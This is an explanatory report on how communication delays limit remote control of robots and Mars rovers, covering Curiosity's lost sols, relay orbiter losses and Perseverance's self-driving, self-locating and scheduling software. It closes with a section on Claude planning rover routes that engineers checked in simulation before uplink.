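A predictive display changes only what the operator sees, so it suits delays of a few seconds. A computer on the operator's side simulates the robot arm's response to each command and immediately draws the result over the delayed video. Sheridan (1984) explains that the drawing shows where the real arm will be when the command reaches it. If the operator stops moving, the arm in the video catches up with the drawing after one round-trip delay. The drawing lets the operator make several moves in a row without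 waiting after each.

Sheridan reports that such displays cut completion times by "50-150 percent" at delays of 1 to 3 seconds. A cut of more than 100% is impossible, so he may have meant that tasks took 50% to 150% longer without the displays. In that case, the displays cut completion times by between a third and three fifths.

A predictive display is only as accurate as the simulation behind it. A computer can predict an arm moving through empty space much better than a wheel slipping on sand or a peg catching on the edge of a hole, and prediction errors have more time to build up when the delay is longer. In Walker and colleagues' swarm experiment, a predictive display still seemed to help at a delay of 20 seconds, but those robots were crossing open ground. Many real links have longer delays than the 1 to 3 seconds Sheridan describes. Penin and Matsumoto, in *Teleoperation With Time Delay.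 A Survey and Its Use in Space Robotics*, put the usual total delay for robots in Earth orbit at 7 seconds.

With safeguarded driving, the operator still steers, but the robot stops or turns away when its own sensors detect an obstacle. At 2 kilometers per hour and a 5-second delay, an operator cannot prevent a collision with anything that appears less than about 3 meters ahead, but the robot can react in a fraction of a second. The operator may still overshoot, but is less likely to wreck the robot. Because the robot depends on frequent steering commands, this method also works best when delays last only seconds.

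Waypoints allow longer delays because each command gives the robot more to do. If a route takes one minute to drive and the operator sends the next route only after seeing the result, the robot is moving 92% of the time with a 5-second delay. With a 20-minute delay, that falls to 5%. Longer routes would keep it moving more of the time, but only if it can keep track of its position, which the real robot that Crandall and colleagues tested had trouble doing.

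Supervisory control can work despite delays of many minutes, as long as the operator's plan also specifies what the robot should check and when it should stop.

The robot does not need to be very capable for this to help. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews 30 years of research and describes a range of options. In a simple one, a remote arm switches to local control when it touches something, so it gives way like a spring instead of pressing harder. This helps with the final alignment, which suffered most from delay in Black's experiment and is therefore the part to automate first.

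A fully autonomous robot chooses what to do next, so it can keep working while it waits for a command. The operator can still change its goal, but the change takes effect only when the signal arrives. The robot's neglect time must therefore be longer than the round-trip delay plus the time the operator needs to decide on a response. A robot with a neglect time of half a minute could cope with most delays to the Moon if its operator decided quickly, but one on Mars would have to work alone for at least 8 minutes, and for as long as 48 when the planets are far apart.

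## What does waiting for instructions cost a Mars rover?

A signal takes at most about 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, but a rover there usually waits a day or more for its next instructions. Most of that wait comes from the orbiters' schedules and the hours people on Earth spend planning or sleeping.

The most detailed evidence comes from Curiosity, a car-sized rover that landed in August 2012. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016), in *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, interviewed people who run the mission and went through its records sol by sol to find out what was slowing it down. (A sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes.)

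### From one uplink to the next

On a typical sol, Curiosity receives its commands in the morning, in a transmission called the uplink. It carries them out in blocks, for example observations, then a drive, then photographs of the new surroundings. Each block includes spare time in case the work takes longer than predicted. If the spare time runs out, the rover cuts the activity short so that the next block can start on time.

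The rover sends data to an orbiter three to five times a sol, and the orbiter relays them to Earth. The rover could send them directly, but that takes far longer, and Mars's rotation hides Earth from a rover for about 12 hours a day, according to Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026).

The last relay to Earth whose data arrive before the next planning shift begins is called the decisional pass. Before this pass, the rover has to collect any data the planners need for the next plan. Afterward it can still make observations, but it must not drive away, or the planners would be choosing targets from photographs of a place it had already left.

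The planning team starts its shift by checking the rover's condition and how the last plan went. Scientists then choose targets, engineers turn the choices into commands, and the team reviews everything before the next morning's uplink. A shift takes six to seven hours on average, according to NASA's mission blog post *Sols 3757-3758*. Other planners, working about a week ahead, give each shift an outline, which saves time unless new data make the team change the plan.

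Even when Mars is at its farthest, signal travel takes up only about 3% of a cycle that lasts one sol.

### Restricted sols

A one-sol cycle is possible only if the planning shift fits between the decisional pass and the next uplink. For most of the mission, Curiosity's team has worked only in the daytime on Earth, so the shift often does not fit. The times in this example are invented and assume a shift from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m.

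| Time on Earth | What happens on Earth | What happens on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:20 a.m. | The team sends a plan for two sols | Sol 1: the rover drives to a new place and photographs it |
| Day 1, 6:00 p.m. | The photographs arrive after the team has gone home | The rover has finished its main work for the sol |
| Day 2, 8:00 a.m. | The team starts planning from the photographs | Night is ending |
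| Day 2, 11:00 a.m. | The uplink time passes with the new plan unfinished | Sol 2: the rover carries out the rest of the old plan |
| Day 2, 3:00 p.m. | The new plan is ready | Sol 2 continues |
| Day 3, 11:40 a.m. | The team sends the new plan | Sol 3: the rover examines targets from the sol 1 photographs |

Nearly 42 hours pass between the arrival of the photographs and the uplink of the plan based on them. Planning takes 7 of those hours. The photographs sit unused for 14 hours until the shift starts, and the finished plan is held for almost 21 hours until the next uplink. A night shift starting at 6 p.m. on day 1 would have finished ten hours before the uplink on day 2, and the rover would not have lost a sol.

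Sol 2 in this example is a restricted sol, meaning its activities are limited because data from the rover reach the planners too late. The rover can still work, but it cannot aim its instruments at particular rocks that nobody on Earth has seen yet. It also must stay where it is, because the team is planning from photographs of that spot.

*Expressing Campaign Intent to Increase Productivity of Planetary Exploration Rovers* (Gaines, Rabideau and colleagues, 2017) reports that Curiosity photographed a mineral vein, which the team named Catabola, after a drive on sol 1439. The rover spent sol 1440 on observations without chosen targets, then examined the vein on sol 1441 and found high levels of boron.

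A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the uplink comes about 40 minutes later each day. A week later, the uplink in the example would come at around 3:40 p.m., and the same shift would finish in time. The mission therefore moves in and out of restricted periods in a cycle of about 37 days.

In Curiosity's first four years or so, 41% of its sols were restricted. Weekends and holidays have a similar effect, because the team plans several sols at once and then takes time off. Gaines and colleagues describe these breaks separately, so the 41% may not include them.

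### How three campaigns used their sols

The researchers examined three campaigns, each a period in which the team pursued one scientific goal. At Pahrump Hills, the rover surveyed the lowest layer of a mountain, driving 152 meters in 19 sols. The Artist's Drive campaign was mainly travel, and the rover covered 567 meters in 24 sols. At Marias Pass, the rover studied a place where two rock formations meet, driving 130 meters in 24 sols.

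For each sol, the researchers compared the plan with the rover's data and the team's written reports. Gaines, Doran and colleagues, in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, then sorted the sols by how much they contributed to the campaign:

| Type of sol | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign work | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Campaign work within a plan for several sols | 2 | 4 | 4 |
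| Extra drives that the team had not expected to need | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Little campaign work because data were missing after a drive | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Campaign work put off to deal with a problem | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Almost nothing planned, for lack of planning time | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 24 |

Excluding the two kinds of campaign work, the rover made little progress toward the goal on 11 of 19 sols at Pahrump Hills (58%), 11 of 24 at Artist's Drive (46%) and 10 of 24 at Marias Pass (42%). In total, that is 32 of 67 sols, or almost half.

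The rover used some of these sols to do science unrelated to the campaign, maintain its equipment and keep measuring its environment. But it could have done more on some of the sols that count as campaign work. When the team planned several sols at once, it sometimes had to schedule a drive later than it otherwise would have.

### Delay, terrain and working hours

Missing data and lack of planning time account for 15 of the 32 sols. Extra drives account for 13, and problems that made the team put off campaign work account for the other 4.

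Most of those 15 sols depended on the team's working hours as well as on distance. People working nights and weekends could have sent new plans sooner, but teams cannot easily keep that up for years. One of the 13 interviewees said that any sustainable level of output has to take the team's longevity into account. Without the signal delay, an operator could respond during the rover's workday, and much of the overnight planning would be unnecessary.

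Terrain had a clearer effect. The ground was harder to cross at Artist's Drive and Marias Pass, where extra drives took up 11 of 48 sols, compared with 2 of 19 at Pahrump Hills. Pahrump Hills lost more to missing data because seven of its nine planning shifts fell in restricted periods, which Gaines and colleagues attribute largely to chance.

The two campaigns with similar terrain and schedules had nearly the same mix of sols, although one was a journey and the other a study of a single area. The researchers conclude that terrain and restricted sols mattered more than the campaign's goal. That is reasonable, but three campaigns are too few to say how much each factor contributed.

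The rover also did less per sol when a plan covered more than one sol, because the team could not write and check enough commands in one shift to fill the longer plans. Its computer was in use for an average of 611 minutes per sol under one-sol plans, 537 under two-sol plans and 519 under three-sol plans.

The rover also had energy left over. Gaines and colleagues estimate that this energy could have supported another 62 to 72 hours of work in each campaign, or 2.6 to 3.8 hours per sol. Planners have to predict energy use cautiously, because a rover that uses too much may shut down everything nonessential and wait for help. Better predictions would recover some of this time even if the communication schedule stayed the same.

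The researchers acknowledge that they chose campaigns with a lot of driving and remote observation, the activities they wanted to improve, and left out campaigns devoted to drilling and sampling. Their interviewees said that restricted sols were a serious problem when the rover was driving. A rover that stays beside one rock for weeks probably loses less to them, so the "almost half" figure should not be applied to the whole mission.

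It was also sometimes hard to tell which goal an activity served, and the team's reports did not record every idea planners considered and dropped. Experienced planners may have stopped suggesting ideas they knew would not fit, and this loss would not appear in the records.

The number of productive sols also does not measure the quality of the science. The team found Pahrump Hills the most satisfying of the three campaigns, although it had the smallest share of productive sols. The campaign had a good long-term plan, and the rover made a quick survey first so that scientists could choose the best places for a later visit. The scientists had weeks to think about what they had seen, so some of the waiting was useful.

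### When a drive stops early

Operators on Earth can't stop Curiosity in real time, so its fault-protection software stops it when it detects or predicts an unsafe state. Engineers set the software's limits for each drive using photographs of the route and the rover's recent performance on similar ground. On sol 1789, for example, the right wheels were in sand and the left wheels were on firmer ground. The wheels slipped, the rover turned further off course than its limit allowed, and the software ended the drive.

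Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, count 738 attempted drives up to August 2019. The rover completed 622 of them, and its software prevented or cut short the other 116 (15.7%). Mobility problems accounted for 63 of these, and faults in other systems for 53.

Curiosity still covered 91.7% of the distance it attempted, because many of the stopped drives covered part of their route. It fell about 1.9 kilometers short over seven years, an average of 17 meters per stopped drive.

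The rover loses more time to the stops. After a stop, the team has to find out where the rover is and why it stopped, then write a new drive and send it. If the data arrive in time for the next shift, the rover can continue on the next sol. In a restricted period, it has to wait until the sol after that, and a weekend can make the wait longer. Any close study planned for the destination is delayed too. With no delay, an operator could look at the pictures and might have the rover moving again within minutes.

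If each of the 116 stops had delayed Curiosity by one sol, they would have taken just under 5% of its first 2,488 sols. Extra drives took 23% of the sols at Artist's Drive and Marias Pass, but those campaigns involved a lot of driving over difficult ground. Over the full seven years, Curiosity attempted fewer than one drive for every three sols.

Looser limits would mean fewer stops but a higher risk of serious damage. A stopped rover loses a few sols at most, but one that digs itself into sand may never drive again.

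### The missed uplink of July 2023

Sometimes the team finishes a plan but cannot send it. On Friday, July 7, 2023, planners prepared what NASA's *Sols 3882-3884* (2023) called an "action-packed weekend" for Curiosity. Then a transmitter failed at a station of the Deep Space Network, the large antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. The rover never received the plan and ran out of instructions, a state the team calls "runout".

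Nothing was wrong with the rover itself. NASA's *Sols 3885-3886* (2023) explains that Curiosity can recognize when it has no new plan and send a short "runout beep" to show that it is otherwise working normally. The team received the beep and knew it could try again. NASA's *Sols 1657-1658* describes an earlier runout, during which the rover waited for commands and did some basic monitoring of its environment.

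On Monday, the team put much of the lost work into a new plan for two sols, including a very similar drive. The rover's batteries held more charge than usual because it had done so little. Planners used the extra charge for about 60 more minutes of science, which made up for only a small part of the lost weekend.

Curiosity's neglect curve that weekend would have looked like a step. The rover's performance fell almost to zero when its commands ran out and stayed there, without endangering the rover. A longer list of commands would have delayed the drop, but the team would have had to write it before seeing the results of the previous drive.

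### Solar conjunction

At solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars, a rover goes longer without commands, but the team can prepare for it. NASA stops sending commands because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt them, and JPL warns that a corrupted command might make a spacecraft behave unexpectedly. Signals from Mars are less of a concern. In 2023, NASA expected to receive health reports from its spacecraft throughout the two-week pause, except for two days when Mars was completely behind the Sun.

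The pause during conjunction can last longer than two weeks. Thompson (2025), in *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*, dates the most recent one from December 27, 2025, to January 20, 2026. A couple of weeks before it began, the team sent Curiosity a plan for 25 sols, then drove the rover onto a ridge where it could park safely. Instruments that measure weather, radiation and neutrons kept running. During the 2021 conjunction, NASA expected its spacecraft to store most of their data until the pause ended.

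The pause limited Curiosity's work before communication stopped. Starting the Friday before, the team could not use two instruments on the robotic arm, and the team's last ordinary plan contained very few activities.

A 25-sol pause for conjunction every 26 months takes up about 3% of the rover's time. Restricted sols were far more frequent, but the rover can usually do more on one than during conjunction.

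### Relays and staffing in 2026

Gaines and colleagues expected waiting to become a bigger problem as NASA's orbiters aged. Curiosity relied on orbiters that passed overhead at about the same local time each sol, which gave it a dependable relay at the end of each sol's activities. Newer orbiters pass overhead at less regular times. They expected the share of restricted sols to be much higher than 41% if the mission had to rely on an orbiter such as MAVEN, which has a very elongated orbit.

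NASA lost contact with MAVEN in December 2025 and formally ended its mission in June 2026. The orbiter had carried the second-largest share of the relay traffic, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Mars mission MAVEN is lost forever* (2026). To make up for the loss, NASA arranged extra passes by other orbiters, and the rover teams changed their daily planning (NASA, 2025). A NASA official quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Officially Ends the MAVEN Mission Months After Losing Contact* did not expect the changes to affect scientific output.

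The network then lost Mars Odyssey, whose mission NASA (2026) declared over on December 8, 2026. Two of the wheels that aimed the orbiter had now failed, and it had almost no fuel left to aim itself with thrusters instead. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and the European Space Agency's Trace Gas Orbiter remain, with the European Mars Express as a backup.

Perseverance, NASA's other active Mars rover, had trouble with its own relay radios at the same time. On October 30, its main radio stopped responding, and the rover's computer switched to the backup after about 100 seconds. Engineers then found that the backup transmitted at only about half power, so they stopped using both. The rover could still communicate directly with Earth, but the team paused its science to leave that slow link free for diagnostic data. A rover that can receive commands may therefore still be unproductive if it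 cannot send back what it finds. Posch (2026) reports in *The Mars Odyssey Orbiter Mission Ends While Perseverance Returns To Science* that by December 8, Perseverance had returned to science using the backup radio at 70–80% of normal power.

Less information is available about staffing. The 41% figure covers roughly Curiosity's first 1,300 sols, and JPL does not seem to have published a newer one. By late 2026, the rover had operated for about 5,100 sols, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Rovers Close Out Year of Records, New Science* (2026). Around the time of the missed uplink in 2023, the team wrote successive plans on a Wednesday, a Friday and a Monday, so the rover was still working from multi-sol plans. NASA's *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4788-4797* (2026) mentions drilling over a weekend in January 2026, but that does not show how many sols were restricted.

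Blue Origin is due to have a new relay orbiter working at Mars by 2030, according to the Hebrew article *NASA's Mars Orbiter Fleet Is Aging* (Blizovsky, 2026). The orbiter could reduce the time that data wait on Mars for a relay, but data that reach Earth in the evening would still wait for the morning shift.

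## How much of the Mars delay cost has on-board autonomy recovered?

A new relay orbiter would shorten a rover's wait for instructions, while better on-board software can reduce how often the rover needs them. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, finds its own way around obstacles for most of the distance it drives, and in May 2025 it passed Curiosity's total distance in a third as many sols. Software has taken over much less of the work of deciding what to study.

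Nobody seems to have analysed Perseverance's records sol by sol, as researchers did with Curiosity's, so there is no overall figure for the time autonomy has saved. But the Curiosity study suggests that better driving alone could recover only some of the lost time. In the three campaigns it covered, 32 of 67 sols brought little progress, and 13 of those went to extra drives. If self-driving had made all 13 unnecessary, 19 of the remaining 54 sols would still have achieved little, mostly because planners lacked data or time.

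### How Perseverance drives itself

Planners on Earth still choose each drive's destination and waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, and mark areas that the rover must not enter. The rover then relies on its self-driving system, AutoNav, and in particular on a program called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav).

The rover's navigation cameras take pairs of pictures of the ground from slightly different positions. The software calculates the distance to each point from the shift between the two pictures, then uses these distances to map the terrain's height. ENav then chooses the maneuver that will best move the rover safely toward its goal, according to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020).

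To choose a route, ENav compares about 1,700 paths, most of them within 6 meters of the rover. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), ENav first ranks the paths by factors such as travel time and roughness. It then checks only a handful of the best for collisions, because the check is slow and the rover's processor is about as powerful as a home computer from the late 1990s.

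ENav looks for hazards up to 15 meters ahead and checks the ground under each wheel separately, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). It also accounts for the rover's heading because the rover is longer than it is wide. JPL says this more precise check lets Perseverance cross much denser rock fields than Curiosity can.

While driving, the rover measures its progress by visual odometry, tracking ground features from one photograph to the next. Counting wheel turns would not be enough, because wheels slip. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 1 meter but the photographs show the rover moved only half a meter, the slip is 50%.

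The rover stops if slip, tilt or motor current exceeds a limit, if visual odometry fails too often, or if ENav finds no safe path. Not every stop indicates a problem. Verma, Maimone and colleagues write in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that every self-driven route should end with a "fault" showing that the rover used all its available time.

Curiosity had to stop and calculate before each move when it drove itself. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can usually plan its next move while its wheels are turning, which JPL calls "thinking while driving".

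### What "over 90% autonomous" means

NASA and the press often report that Perseverance has driven more than 90% of its distance autonomously. The figures from Maimone, Verma and colleagues, in *Roving on the Edge*, which run to December 11, 2025, put only about 75% in the mode in which the rover steers around obstacles by itself:

| Mode | What the rover does | Distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
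| Hazard-avoiding | Chooses its own path around obstacles | 31,857 m | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops before an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores any map it has made | 9,911 m | 23.4% |

The total is 42.3 kilometers of commanded driving. JPL gave the distance traveled as almost 40 kilometers at about the same time.

An earlier version of the table explains the gap between 75% and 90%. Verma and colleagues split the unguarded distance up to September 2024 by what the cameras were doing. They count driving as autonomous if the rover was mapping the terrain, even when it followed the route from Earth without using the map. By that date, hazard-avoiding driving made up 75.1% of the distance, guarded driving 0.6% and unguarded driving with mapping 15.3%, for a total of 91%.

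People had therefore chosen the exact path for about a sixth of the "autonomous" distance. The 75% figure better measures how well the rover copes with neglect, because it covers only driving in which the rover could deal with an unexpected rock by itself.

Curiosity drove about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum. The article does not define "autonomously", but 6.2% is far from either figure for Perseverance.

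### Longer drives from a single plan

Autonomy has increased how far Perseverance can drive on one set of instructions, but has hardly changed its speed. The rover averaged 93 meters per hour in hazard-avoiding mode and 82 in unguarded mode. The most it has driven in one sol is 403 meters in hazard-avoiding mode and 93 meters in unguarded mode. The unguarded distance is not a strict limit, since planners may use that mode mainly for short stretches. But they cannot safely plan an exact path over ground they have not seen clearly, whereas the rover photographs that ground when it gets there.

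The 403 meters were part of a record drive of 411.7 meters on June 19, 2025. At 93 meters per plan, the same drive would have taken five plans. With a new plan every sol, it would have taken four more sols, and restricted sols or a weekend would have added more.

The record drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Maimone and colleagues attribute its length partly to careful timing. The team had the rover start as soon as its motors were warm enough and continue until sunlight was about to enter the cameras' view. The previous record, also Perseverance's, was 347.7 meters. When Perseverance landed, the record was 219 meters, set by Opportunity in 2005. Perseverance drove farther than 219 meters on 37 sols up to August 2025.

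A self-driving rover can also keep moving while its team has time off. During its first year on Mars, Perseverance drove 509.75 meters under a single three-sol plan, without intervention from Earth. NASA says this is harder than driving the same distance under three separate plans, because it adds uncertainty and complexity. Over a weekend or holiday, though, the rover would often otherwise stay parked.

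JPL estimates that Perseverance crossed one boulder field about half a kilometer wide in a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed. No other rover has tried to cross it, so the comparison relies on engineers' judgment.

Driving takes up only a small part of the mission's time. On one quick journey, Perseverance covered 4.4 kilometers in 26 drives over 70 sols, so it did not drive on 44 of them. Up to December 2025, it had spent 467 hours in its three driving modes, an average of 16 minutes per sol. Better driving software saves time by reducing the number of plans needed to reach a place, but it cannot shorten the work there.

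### Other reasons Perseverance outpaces Curiosity

When Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance, it had averaged about 24 meters per sol since landing, compared with Curiosity's 8. Several differences between the missions contributed to this gap.

Maimone and colleagues attribute part of the increase in autonomous driving speed to Perseverance's second computer and its image processor. Estimates of the increase vary. In Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*, Michael McHenry of JPL puts it at four or five times, while his colleague Masahiro Ono told IEEE Spectrum that it was about tenfold.

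Curiosity's wheels are another reason. Small, sharp rocks began puncturing them early in the mission, and the rover's self-driving software did not avoid such rocks. "Curiosity couldn't AutoNav because of the wheel-wear issue," the engineer Jennifer Trosper said, according to Mars Daily. Curiosity's 6% therefore partly reflects a decision to protect the wheels, and better navigation software on the same wheels might not have raised it much. Perseverance has sturdier wheels and more clearance under its body.

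The missions' plans also differ. Perseverance collects samples at sites that can be far apart, and its team allows long drives between them. A rover that spends weeks studying each outcrop will cover less ground, however well it drives.

The terrain also helped, at least at first. For three years, Perseverance could drive itself almost everywhere on the crater floor while keeping to a cautious slope limit.

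Comparing drives within one mission avoids the differences in wheels and computers. From March 20 to May 24, 2024, Perseverance could not use AutoNav because the ground was too steep or too rocky for the software's settings, so planners guided it by hand. Once it reached smoother ground in an old river valley, it drove itself again and covered 1.1 kilometers in nine drives. But the smoother ground would have made driving easier in any mode, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of autonomy either.

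### Where planners had to step in

A tilt limit of 16 degrees stopped AutoNav in 2024. Engineers had based it on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand, but Perseverance followed it on firm ground too. The team set out to revise the settings and used simulations to check that a higher limit would not harm overall performance. By late 2024, the rover was driving itself on slopes steeper than 20 degrees.

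Changes to the software itself took longer. The group formed in April 2024, but the rover did not start using the new version until August 2025. Engineers could not test it fully before then because they had removed motors from Perseverance's double on Earth to see how long the motors would last. The rover needed less help with each drive, but its self-driving system still depended on months of human work.

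The climb to the crater rim exposed a different weakness. In autumn 2024, the rover started up a slope called Summerland Trail, where the soil was loose. Drive after drive ended early because the wheels slipped too much, even after planners had raised the slip limit. The slope had looked easy because it was only moderately steep and its soil resembled ground that both rovers had crossed before.

Planners then noticed rocks sticking out on the northern side of the hill and guessed that the footing would be better there. To get there, they had the rover drive across the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once. They also added settings that let AutoNav work with slip above 50%. Perseverance reached the top after about three weeks.

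Human help was not always enough. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, so the rover moved less than 6 centimeters for each meter its wheels turned. The scientists gave up on studying the bedrock there and sent the rover elsewhere.

AutoNav detects large rocks and steep slopes well, but it cannot recognize sand, so planners mark sandy areas as off-limits. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that terrain maps in general have a similar limit, because the shape of the ground does not show how soft it is or how much the wheels will slip. The paper proposes adding a learned estimate of how easily the rover can cross the ground while keeping the existing shape-based safety checks.

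Flat-looking ground can also cause problems if it has too few visible details. Near the top of the climb, Perseverance came to a 75-meter stretch so bland that visual odometry could not find enough features to track. The first two drives across it, on sols 1339 and 1342, stopped early. During the second, the rover failed to measure its motion 21 times in 50 meters.

Visual odometry has otherwise been very dependable, with a success rate of 99.83% over the mission. This stretch accounted for 34 failures, or 42% of all those up to December 2025, on less than 0.2% of the distance. The same bland ground caused all 34, so they were not independent. A planner who assumed independence and used the overall rate would have expected no failures in those 75 meters.

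For the next drive, on sol 1347, planners turned off the usual protection against these failures and wrote commands that required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 meters. According to its design specifications, the rover could still free itself after its wheels had turned for 20 meters without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the wheels were unlikely to dig in. Failures continued for 26 meters, until the rover reached ground with more visible detail and visual odometry worked normally again.

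The rover had stopped correctly under its rules, but the planners decided those rules were too strict for this place. They could do so because they knew the rover's mechanical limits and could judge the ground from experience. On soft sand, relaxing the rules in the same way might have let the rover dig itself in. An agent that relaxes its own limits would need to tell when the ground makes that safe, which is harder than detecting that a measurement has failed.

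### Finding its own position

Small errors in visual odometry add up, and after a long drive Perseverance's estimate of its position can be off by as much as 35 meters. If the rover calculates that it may be too close to dangerous ground, it stops and waits for help from Earth. Mapping experts compare its photographs with orbital images and send it the correct position, which can take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

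The rover can now make this comparison itself. It takes five pairs of photographs of its surroundings, converts them into a view from above, and looks for the matching place on a map the team has sent. The process takes about two minutes and gives the rover's position to within about 25 centimeters. Before using the method on Mars, engineers tested it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right place every time.

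The rover's main computers are too slow for the calculation, so Perseverance runs it on a commercial phone processor originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. That processor is at least 20 times faster, but its memory has no protection against radiation. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 bits in that memory that flip at random.

The software was changed to avoid the faulty memory bits and to repeat the position calculation until two results agree to within about 10 centimeters. On February 2, 2026, after the rover had driven itself 159 meters, the first attempt failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical positions, and the rover accepted the result. When it used the software again on February 16, it needed only two attempts.

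JPL writes that Perseverance can now drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home", but other limits remain. The map for the February tests covered about 1 square kilometer, and the rover still cannot recognize sand. It also has to stop when sunlight gets into its cameras. Maimone told collectSPACE that the team parks the rover by mid-afternoon if it is heading toward the Sun.

Results from later in 2026 do not yet show a faster pace. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports that Perseverance's total reached 45.22 kilometers on October 11, farther than any other vehicle has driven on another world. NASA (2026) announced the record the next day. Perseverance took five and a half years to drive that far, while Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover nearly the same distance.

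But the rover's longest one-sol drive was still the one from June 2025. Since mid-December, it had driven about 5 kilometers in 290 sols, or 18 meters per sol, compared with 23 meters per sol over the whole mission. The solar conjunction in January accounts for some of the lost time. The team had also planned to spend the year looking for rocks to sample, and a known position helps only when the rover has far to drive.

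### Scheduling its own day

Curiosity often had energy left over because plans from Earth have to be cautious. A scheduler on the rover can work with the actual time and battery charge.

Perseverance has an on-board planner called Simple Planner. The robotics team has used it for all its activities since sol 934, in late 2023. Verma and colleagues report that on-board planning saves energy and leaves more time for driving and sampling. It recovers time within a sol without requiring faster replies from Earth.

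JPL tested a more ambitious scheduler in its Self-Reliant Rovers project. In *Self-Reliant Rover Design for Increasing Mission Productivity*, Gaines, Russino and colleagues describe how operators would send it goals instead of a timetable. These goals might include pictures of a distant target, an atmospheric measurement every 3 hours, and a survey every 75 meters along the way.

The scheduler builds a plan one action at a time, trying different next steps and dropping any partial plan that cannot lead to a better result than the others. Given enough time, it finds the best plan under the operators' priorities. If time is short, it uses the best plan it has found so far. A small delay only shifts the remaining actions, while a serious obstacle makes the scheduler plan again from the start.

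The design also had software to recognize slippery ground, find the rover's position and work out why a drive had stopped. Many stops have harmless causes, such as slower progress than planners expected, and a rover that could identify those causes might continue without waiting for operators. Perseverance now uses a form of on-board position-finding on Mars.

### Choosing what to study

Self-driving brings a rover to new rocks sooner, but it saves less time if the rover then waits for scientists to choose among them. In 2018, the Self-Reliant Rovers team tested whether a rover could make some of those choices. JPL scientists set goals for a test rover in the Mars Yard, an outdoor test area at JPL, and had only limited contact with it over several simulated sols. The rover had to reach and observe several rock formations. Scientists could train its software to recognize a type of rock by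 labeling examples in earlier photographs.

JPL reports that the rover needed 80% fewer sols than Curiosity's mission needed for a similar campaign. At that rate, Curiosity's 19-sol survey at Pahrump Hills would have taken about four sols. The scientists thought the approach suited surveys and long drives.

The 80% figure probably overstates what a rover on Mars would save. During its survey, Curiosity was also observing a passing comet, studying clouds and dust, and maintaining its equipment. The test rover worked on familiar ground near its engineers. A four-sol survey would also have given scientists less time to think, and that time proved useful at Pahrump Hills.

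A second set of trials tested a rover that could interpret its own measurements. Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025), in *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, took a four-wheeled research rover called Zoë to two sites in Arizona and, in a second year, one in Utah, to investigate how the rocks at each site had formed. Before the rover set out, scientists used aerial data to map how likely each of six kinds of origin was at each place.

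Zoë identified minerals from the light that rocks reflected, updated the probabilities of the possible origins, and chose its next stop where the uncertainty was greatest. For example, if two origins are equally likely and the rover finds a mineral that is four times as likely under the first, the probability of the first rises from 50% to 80%. If an observation fit none of the origins on its map, the rover would contact the scientists.

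Noe Dobrea and colleagues compared the self-directed rover with a team that directed the rover step by step, and with an astronaut and rover working together. The self-directed rover collected data faster than the human-directed one and produced more science per command cycle (the period from one set of commands to the next). This measure is sensible because Mars missions are short of command cycles. But it also favors autonomy almost by design, because a rover that takes more measurements between messages will score higher even if a scientist would have skipped some of them.

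The first year also showed that the rover could miss things because its table linking minerals to origins included too few minerals. The researchers had limited the table because computing time grew with the square of the number of minerals. For the second year, they grouped similar minerals into classes, which let them include many more.

An incomplete table is a worse problem than a slow one. If a mineral is missing from the table, detecting it cannot change the probabilities, even if a geologist would find it informative. Because many minerals can form in more than one way, the rest of the evidence might still point to a plausible origin, and the rover would then not call for help.

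Zoë also had advantages that no Mars rover has. It used satellite navigation, and it carried a modern laptop-class processor, so computing time rarely limited it in the field.

On Mars, software makes narrower scientific choices. The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity could analyze their own images to capture dust devils. Perseverance carries an X-ray instrument called PIXL, which measures what a rock is made of at many small points and adjusts its data collection based on the results. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) reports 52 scans over 951 sols and describes this as the first time a spacecraft on another planet has made decisions by analyzing composition. PIXL's software can improve the study of a rock once the instrument is in place, but choosing which rock to visit is a much bigger decision.

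### Routes that an AI drew on Earth

Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8, 2025, and 246 meters on December 10 along routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude ran on Earth, not on the rover, and did a job that human planners normally do before the uplink.

Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out waypoints. It built the route from 10-meter segments, critiqued and revised its draft, then wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers ran the commands through a rover simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. AutoNav still handled the obstacles between waypoints.

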